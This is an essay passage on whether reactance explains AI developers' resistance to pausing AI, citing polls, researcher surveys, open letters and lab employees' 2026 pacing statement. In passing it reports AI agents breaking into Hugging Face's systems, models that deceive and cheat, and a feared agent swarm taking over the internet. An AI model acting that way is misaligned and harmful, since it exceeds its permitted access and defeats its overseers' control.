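Large polls also suggest that the details of a proposal matter. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions put to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The institute also reports in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that most of these voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or no rules. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in another poll wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

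Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports tests of messages that pair a threat with a plan. One script predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises everyone affected a new job, healthcare and housing. The firm ranked messages of this kind among its most effective, but it measured effectiveness by how much they increased support for the Democratic Party, which is a poor guide to support for slowing AI down. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) also calls the jobs prediction false.

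No known study has tested public reactions to Amodei's September essay or to any other call to slow down made since then.

### The public gives up little in a pause

Most Americans supported a pause before these tests. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 favored a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the 2023 pause letter, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until someone proves that advanced AI is safe.

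Reactance theory gives little reason to expect anything else, since few of those surveyed train AI models for a living. A pause might delay a better chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a nurse or an accountant from doing their job. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) showed Americans anonymous quotations about AI. The most popular, from Pope Leo XIV, called on the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment in their work, and 60% of voters agreed, though almost none of them would have had to do it themselves.

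Members of the public may see AI itself as the threat to their freedom. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) is one of the few studies in this area to measure perceived threat to freedom, though it concerned political campaigns that use AI to contact voters. In the United States, this use of AI increased perceived threat more among people who considered AI risky, but the British sample didn't show the same pattern. If some Americans already feel that AI restricts them, they might welcome a pause as a way to regain some freedom, while a developer would experience it as a loss.

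Developers may also judge the messages differently from the public. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them, but he calls the tested messages propaganda. Ng is only one developer, but his complaint shows how a message about jobs or children could win over voters and still anger the people who build AI. Even a reliable finding that a message increases public support for a pause would therefore be a poor guide to how someone at a frontier lab would react to it.

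## Why do some AI developers oppose slowing down?

Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to developers' views than public polls, although many respondents work at universities and have never trained a frontier model. The researchers surveyed worry more about misuse than about extinction, and they disagree about how fast AI should advance. No known survey has asked them whether a call to pause threatened their freedom or made them angry, so any signs of reactance have to be found in the reasons they give for opposing a slowdown. Ordinary disagreement explains most of those reasons at least as well as reactance does.

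### What worries AI researchers

In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their values and their hopes for the technology. The first results appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues think it is the largest survey of its kind (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open question was "What worries you most about AI?" For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The table shows some of the categories.

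| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
| Keeping AI aligned with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| AI developing too fast | 1.6% |
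| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Progress stalling or pausing | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction. That is a fair reading, but a researcher could take extinction seriously and still name something else as their biggest worry.

Researchers in industry and universities were about equally likely to name existential risk. If researchers denied the danger to protect their work, we might expect those in industry to mention it less, because they would lose more from a pause. But most companies that employ AI researchers don't train frontier models, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

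Few answers concerned the pace of AI. About 59 people worried that it was moving too fast, and about 37 worried that progress might stall or pause. So in 2024, hardly any of these researchers seem to have worried that someone would stop their work. The 4% figure for regulation adds little evidence, because that category combines complaints about too much regulation with complaints about too little.

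Hype and public misunderstanding each came up more often than existential risk. A researcher with those worries might read a letter about uncontrollable "digital minds" as more hype, and reject it without feeling that it threatened their freedom.

Tech Brew (2025) reported, apparently from the same survey, that 54% of researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. Asked to pick their concerns from a list, 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. Just over half thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as people at most tasks, and 24% disagreed.

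Researchers who think AI does more good than harm could oppose a pause because they expect it to hold back more benefit than harm. Those who consider AGI inevitable might oppose one because they doubt that a delay would change much.

### Should AI advance faster or slower?

In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so a campaigner for a pause would have found both allies and opponents in the field. This is the latest known large survey to ask researchers how fast AI should advance, but they answered it three years ago, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

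Smaller studies suggest that the disagreement is partly related to people's jobs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that asked 111 AI professionals when they would like someone to build AGI. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and some wanted it quickly. Fewer than 20 of the participants worked in industry, so a few people's answers could have produced this difference. People who already favor caution may also choose to work on safety.

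Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Some argued that certain remedies would be worse than the problem. Many worried that AI progress would speed up out of public view and that a few people would gain too much power.

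Academics in these interviews were more skeptical than frontier lab researchers that AI could start improving itself explosively fast. If lab researchers were playing down the danger to protect their freedom to work, we would expect them to be the more skeptical group. Believing in explosive progress might also make their work seem more important to them, so the belief doesn't purely reflect worry. Still, the finding shows that people can consider a danger real and object to the proposed remedy.

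*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a narrower subject but helps show what researchers dislike about restrictions. It surveyed roughly 250 AI researchers and 357 members of the public about AI that has experiences, such as feelings. On a scale from –2 to 2, researchers opposed a government ban on such AI (–0.91) far more than the public did (–0.13). They were nearly as opposed (–0.70) to the idea that developers should never build it, which involves no government order. They were close to neutral on passing regulation now (–0.09) and favored developers adopting safeguards now (0.79).

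They therefore seem mainly to oppose giving up this kind of AI altogether, whether or not a government requires it. Reactance could still contribute, since a rule that developers set for themselves also restricts them. But a general dislike of restrictions wouldn't explain why they were keen on safeguards, which restrict developers too.

### Dietterich's refusal

Some researchers refuse to answer surveys about AI risk. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take part in its 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he explains that he read the questions first and thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

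Dietterich objected mainly that some survey questions required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted funders to pay for careful studies of each risk and benefit instead, because he doubted that respondents were doing a careful analysis.

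Dietterich's objection to the survey looks much more like a complaint about method than reactance. He said he liked some of the questions, and he proposed another way to study the subject. He may have felt that the survey was steering him toward an opinion, which could be read as a cause of reactance, but it didn't ask him to give up any work, and he could refuse it without consequences.

Other researchers disliked or ignored the survey for different reasons. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering it because it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work, so her silence wasn't resistance to warnings about AI.

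Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied, reasonably, that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. But if researchers who dislike the framing tend to decline, as Dietterich did, the results overstate how worried the field is.

### People who signed a letter they disagreed with

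For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the opposite group, people who had signed that year's pause letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories, who included academics, lawyers and company executives.

Almost none of these signatories had expected a six-month pause to happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. They signed anyway, because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention.

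So experts can support a letter even if they dislike its content and wording. However, the study covers only people who signed, so it can't show how many others read the letter and refused to sign because it annoyed them. Most signatories would also have had little to give up, because they didn't train the kind of models the letter covered.

Some signatories thought the letter would make caution easier for developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, said it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", and he suspected that they had slowed down. But Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to create AGI wouldn't let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way. The people he described value a freedom highly, as reactance theory requires, but he was guessing at their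 motives.

The writer and intended audience of a warning may also affect how people respond to it. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked a small group of machine-learning researchers to rate readings on AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces, aimed at people in their own field, to more philosophical ones. They may have found the technical pieces less irritating or better argued. Both studies took place before AI agents could do much damage, so neither is a good guide to what researchers find convincing now.

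### A pledge to stop if others do

A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026), proposed asking lab employees to sign a conditional pledge. They would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for some number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take a holiday, walk out or insist on doing only safety research. Organizers would keep the names secret until enough people had signed.

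The idea for the pledge came partly from the biologists who gave up work on mirror life. The post suggests that many AI researchers may keep working on something that worries them because they feel powerless to change it alone. The plan therefore began with a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevented them.

The LessWrong author wasn't able to lead the project, and no results from such a survey are known. AIWI, an organization that studies how people at AI companies raise concerns, has invited employees of six frontier labs to answer a separate survey about their worries and promised a report, but no results are known from that survey either. This research is hard to do because organizers must confirm that participants work at a lab without revealing them to their employers, and the LessWrong author saw no way to check a work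 email address without some risk.

The pledge would be a useful test because employees would choose whether to sign, rather than being ordered to stop, and would know that their competitors were stopping too. If most still refused, reactance to an outside demand would be an unlikely reason.

The post lists other reasons employees would have for not joining a walkout, including lost income, damaged careers and possible dismissal. Some foreign employees in the United States would have only 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas, and researchers in China might attract their government's attention. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need staff at Musk's company xAI to join in. He also worried that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout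 would achieve little.

### Five kinds of objection

Developers and other AI experts have publicly raised at least five kinds of objection to slowing down. Each could be a sign of reactance, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Objection | Why someone feeling reactance might make it | Why someone else might make it |
|---|---|---|
| We can decide for ourselves | To reassert a threatened freedom | They think the company's own safeguards are good enough |
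| The people asking can't be trusted | To discredit whoever made the demand | The source has a conflict of interest or a poor record |
| The danger is exaggerated | To remove the reason for the restriction | The evidence seems weak |
| A pause wouldn't work | To find a fault in the restriction | Rivals would probably carry on |
| A pause would cost too much | The work seems more valuable now that someone wants to stop it | The loss of money, jobs or benefits is real |

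Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang are the clearest examples of the first kind. Both spoke out in September 2026 after other executives called for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so on its own. He said companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product, and that "we don't need any new laws". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes some technology leaders as "bristling" at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety alone.

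These statements fit reactance better than most. Both men defended the right of companies to decide for themselves, and neither argued that safety was unimportant. But they also claimed that companies have enough reason to be careful without outside pressure, which we can check. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab can therefore stop without being ordered to, but OpenAI did so only after the break-in.

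Zuckerberg and Huang also had business reasons to object. Meta competes with the labs that were proposing to coordinate, and Nvidia sells them chips. Zuckerberg was already more optimistic about AI than some of his rivals, so he might have opposed the proposal however politely it was worded. To make a case for reactance, we would need evidence that either man became keener on rapid progress after hearing the proposal.

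Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but insisted that a handful of organizations must not control it. His objection may have been reactance to his competitors, or a sensible worry about giving them power over Microsoft.

In 2023, critics often attacked the people calling for a pause. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some accused prominent signatories of using the pause letter to hold back competitors, while others said the signatories were ignoring harms that AI was already causing. Reactance theory predicts attacks like these, but some of the suspicion had a factual basis. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* says the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. Several signatures on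 the letter turned out to be fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that ignoring "active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said AI could worsen dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

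Mitchell and her co-authors then published a joint response. They accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said the real problems were exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies more transparent and accountable, and they rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever AI companies choose to build.

These critics were angry, attacked the source and disputed the danger, so a researcher looking only for signs of reactance might count them as a clear case. But they wanted more control over the companies training larger models, and weren't defending a freedom to train them. *Measuring the Machine* also mentions a complaint by the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson that the 2023 statement on extinction was "openly regulatory interference", although that statement didn't ask anyone to stop. In these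 cases, disagreement about which harms matter explains more than reactance does.

Other people deny that AI poses much danger. One researcher in the University College London survey answered, "Nothing, it's just a software," though only 1.4% of answers expressed no concern at all. When AI researchers disagree, it is usually about which dangers deserve attention.

Doubt that a pause would work is even weaker evidence of reactance, because many supporters of a pause share it. The signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study doubted that the pause they had asked for would happen. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, said this was because companies didn't trust one another to stop. A developer who gives the same reason for opposing a pause might be using it as an excuse, but we can't tell from the argument alone.

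Supporters of slowing down also admit that it has downsides. Altman has said that safety measures have "significant costs" and that pacing is worth them. Reactance might make the downsides seem larger than they did before, so we can't learn much about reactance from a single statement about them.

### Bengio's call to leave the labs

Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. On October 8, 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to consider giving up their jobs. This request affected their careers more directly than a pause would, since a pause would only require them to stop a project.

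He tried to avoid sounding judgmental. He acknowledged reasons to stay, such as access to information the public doesn't have, and asked readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the race. But he also told people who truly prioritize safety that it was time to leave. He offered them an alternative in his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build safe AI and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Some readers might be suspicious because he was recruiting as well as warning.

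Bengio also said that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would prevent it. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, when AI turned out to be much more advanced than he had assumed.

This is a rare account of denial by someone who helped to create the technology. Bengio calls it motivated reasoning: he believed what he needed to believe to continue. He doesn't mention anyone trying to stop his research. People can evidently dismiss a danger to protect work they love even when no one threatens their freedom, so a developer's denial isn't enough to show reactance. Bengio was recalling his motives years later, though, and might not remember them accurately.

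His essay also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues, which suggests they felt helpless rather than angry. They accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

Lab employees are not known to have replied publicly to Bengio. They may have agreed with him, ignored him or preferred not to argue in public with someone they respect. The closest thing to a reply is a dispute that began a few weeks later over whether people at AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Its main participants were outside commentators, so it shows which arguments lab employees could have made, but not how they felt about being asked to quit.

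The blogger Scott Alexander opposed making SURA the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. If that fails, Alexander wants to keep open the option of having the more careful companies build powerful AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

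Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that Alexander's plan was in practice the same as a plan to beat everyone else. He argued that in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to reach powerful AI first.

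Alexander's argument could appeal to a developer who resents being told to quit, because it presents staying as a way to protect people. But someone could also accept it after calmly comparing the alternatives.

Before Bengio wrote, people who worry about AI had already made different choices about whether to work at AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, after years of studying the risks of advanced AI. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving for the independent evaluator METR and argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety.

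When Coxon resigned that September, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). They stayed without denying the danger or attacking Coxon for warning about it.

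## Why did lab employees sign the 2026 statement on pacing AI?

On July 28, 2026, six weeks before he resigned, Coxon and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a much milder protest that asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. The signatories included people who train frontier models and people who oppose stopping. If gentler requests arouse less reactance, we would expect them to get this kind of support. But the statement differed from earlier calls in much more than tone, and it came a week after news of an alarming security breach.

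### Three calls compared

The 2023 letter told AI labs to stop doing something, while the employees who signed the 2026 statement asked a government to prepare for something. The table compares both texts with the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes in full.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
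|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All AI labs | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Main verb | "Pause" | "Call for a prohibition" | "Request" support |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing yet |
| When | At once | No date given | Only if a slowdown becomes necessary |
| How it would end | After at least six months | Once scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
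| Who organized it | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Two nonprofits, with help from OpenAI on the wording |
| Who signed | Academics, executives and others, mostly outside the frontier labs | Scientists, public figures and others | Employees of frontier AI companies |

Signing the 2026 statement didn't require researchers to stop training models. The employees who signed wanted "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but didn't specify what the tools would be or when anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

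The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement also treat developers differently. The 2023 letter disputes tech leaders' right to make the choice, stating that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (quoted in the Longterm Wiki). The 2026 statement blames competition for making every company and country afraid to slow down alone. Developers can accept that explanation without feeling accused.

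Reactance theory therefore predicts that the 2026 statement would arouse the least reactance of the three. It might still arouse some, because tools for slowing AI make a slowdown more likely. Mowshowitz complains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that many critics cried "international tyranny" at the mere idea of laying the groundwork.

### Who signed, and who didn't?

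The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. Anthropic employees contributed 533 signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. By September 19 the website of *Pacing the Frontier* showed 1,386.

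The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the early signatures by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for each company. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, or about 4% for the three together. These figures are rough, and Google's is the least reliable because Trask seems to have divided signatures from all over Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

The other 96% didn't necessarily oppose the statement. LinkedIn's totals include recruiters, salespeople and others who may never have heard of it, although a few of them signed too. Some employees may have worried about their careers, since almost a quarter of the first signatories hid their names. Others may have thought the request was too weak to be worth signing.

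Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, were not among the first prominent signatories in July, but both had signed by September. Their absence in July probably didn't mean they opposed the statement.

The list grew by about 190 names in its first few days but by only 62 in the next seven weeks, although the news about AI got more alarming during that time. Most people willing to sign may have done so early, or the organizers may have stopped seeking signatures. Either way, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how worried lab employees were at any given moment.

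### What reasons did they give?

Seventy of the first signatories left public comments. They chose to comment and knew their employers could read what they wrote, so they don't represent everyone who signed. Still, their comments are the best available record of why developers supported such a request.

More than half of the comments mention a race, competition or the need to coordinate with others. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in China and the United States, realized that the others wanted to slow down too.

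At least a dozen people wrote that they wanted the option or ability to slow down, rather than an actual slowdown. This supports the idea that a request about the future attracted them, though they may just have been repeating the statement's language about "the option to buy time".

Some signatories disliked the idea of stopping. Vie McCoy, the OpenAI employee who promised to fight a permanent pause, also wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". McCoy still called the statement the first letter of its kind to be "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something that labs couldn't do by themselves. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

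Others signed despite doubts about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather people planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis. Dawn Song, who helps lead AI research at Meta, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" and thought society might never need it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted" because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

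We might expect a demand to stop AI development to provoke these employees. Several of them were wary of being restricted, and they accepted a request that restricted nobody for the time being. But their comments don't show that forceful wording would have made them angry. They may have judged the limited proposal on its merits and agreed with it, and they might have calmly rejected a demand for an immediate pause on the same basis.

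Other signatories wanted much more than was in the statement. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

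The signatories didn't agree on what slowing down would mean. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it meant moving more of the research effort into safety, not doing less research. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow the race itself. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported the effort but said the idea of pacing needed to be much clearer. An earlier letter asking for a six-month halt left less room for such differences. The more than 1,100 people who signed the 2026 statement may therefore have supported different policies.

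### Did the word "pace" win signatures?

Mowshowitz thinks the statement succeeded because of its wording. It separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pace" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out how bad a catastrophe could be. Employees could therefore sign without believing it was time to act or agreeing with anyone else about the risk of extinction.

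In August Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Eth compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Dean Ball agreed that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. On that reading, "pacing" means a smaller sacrifice than "pausing", and developers may have noticed this difference in substance as well as the difference in tone.

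Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk described earlier, was glad that the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He objected to its opening, which calls a dramatically better future "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a more than 90% chance, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once.

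Soares also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", since he thinks AI's potential to kill everyone is easier to realize than its potential to do good. He called "address emerging risks" ambiguous, because outsiders might think of models that break into other companies' computers while signatories think of machines that replace humanity. He doubted that better security or oversight would help much once AI was rapidly improving itself. In his version of the statement, society "may need the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control.

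Mowshowitz agreed that people ought to be able to write that sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He may well be right about people like McCoy. But nobody offered employees both versions, so we don't know how many fewer would have signed the one with "stop", or whether those who refused would have felt angry or simply disagreed.

Soares and Mowshowitz could both be right, because Soares is mainly concerned with honesty and Mowshowitz with building a coalition. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, signed even though he found the tone too mild and put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. He thought the text was close to the best possible for such a broad group. So the mild wording didn't deter everyone who saw a high risk of catastrophe, and it may have attracted people who were less worried.

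### Other explanations for the signatures

Several other things had changed since 2023, and any of them could have produced a long list of signatories without a change in wording.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, a week before the statement appeared. Nolan reports that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the labs. A real loss of control is a good reason to want a way to slow AI development, however the request is worded.

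But only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the break-in. OpenAI employees had reasons not to bring up their own company's failure, and others may have assumed readers already knew about it. On June 4, before the break-in, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The break-in probably made some people more willing to sign, but it can't explain every signature.

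More of the commenters wrote about the speed of AI progress. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data. He said models were taking over more of his team's work each month and significantly speeding up its progress. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now only gave instructions to Claude. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

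The lab employees who signed had seen the danger they worried about become more plausible in their own work. A developer in that position could have rejected a pause in 2023 and supported pacing in 2026 without feeling reactance either time.

Employees may have signed partly because their employers approved of the statement. Altman told reporters on July 29 that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed it. Anthropic had the highest share of employees who signed, but it also attracts people who worry about AI.

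According to Notebookcheck, the companies endorsed the statement only after it went live, so many of the first 1,134 signatories had probably signed before they saw any public endorsement. They may have known from colleagues that their managers wouldn't mind. At Meta, 62 people, including the chief scientist, signed on the day that Zuckerberg complained about his rivals' talk of "doom". An employer's approval wasn't essential, although 62 is few for a company of Meta's size.

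**Insider authorship.** People may find a limit easier to accept when it comes from colleagues, as biologists did in 1974. The signatories saw the names of people they knew and respected. The two nonprofits that organized the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, were outsiders, but they let at least one lab influence the text. The lab's influence could have reduced reactance. It could also have removed technical mistakes and proposals that the labs would have opposed for business reasons.

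The organizers' choice of whom to approach may explain some of the signatures. Mowshowitz noticed that they seemed to have concentrated on senior people, who signed at a far higher rate than the 4% in Trask's figures. Many of the best-known signatories work on safety, such as Jan Leike at Anthropic and Anca Dragan at Google. Anyone who starts with sympathetic people will collect signatures quickly whatever the letter says. But the list also includes Joseph, Clyde and others who train the models, so safety staff don't account for all the signatures.

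The statement required nothing of its signers. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky complained about this in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "It is their company. They could just stop." Critics also suspected the big labs of using caution to keep out competitors. But Penington pointed out that the labs had a legal reason to involve the government, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

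The explanation that signers had little to lose is the hardest of these to separate from reactance. People usually lose less when a demand threatens their freedom less, so a wish to avoid losses would lead to the same signatures as a dislike of being told what to do. The comments fit a simpler account at least as well, in which many developers were worried, didn't want to slow down alone, and supported a request that wouldn't require them to. Reactance may have mattered for a minority who were suspicious of restrictions, but the comments can be explained without it.

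### From a request to commitments

In August Senator Bernie Sanders made a much blunter demand. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, telling them to "Pause AI development" and threatening Senate action if they didn't. He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if AI became too dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had by then locked down its new model, Astra, and taken extra precautions, but had no interest in a long pause. It released Astra in early September.

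Altman had already been planning the release, and no one is known to have sped up in response to Sanders, though a reactance theorist might see the release as defiance. In a September 4 letter, state lawmakers similarly called on the labs to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

By September some developers were going further than the July statement. On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. The government, which employees had turned to for help, was still worried mainly about losing the race. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China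 wouldn't join one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

In his essay of September 12, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
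- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and made clear that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. The "must" in his title applied to "we", which included his own company. Readers at other labs could take it as an invitation to share a burden rather than an order from an outsider.

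Amodei thought labs could have done little with extra time in 2023. By 2026 he thought they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to study models that could really deceive and cheat. In Witte's terms, he had come to believe in the remedy's response efficacy. He also thought a coordinated plan would let labs do this work without giving up commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

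He had become more frightened at the same time. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. We can't tell from his account whether the greater threat or the more credible remedy changed his mind.

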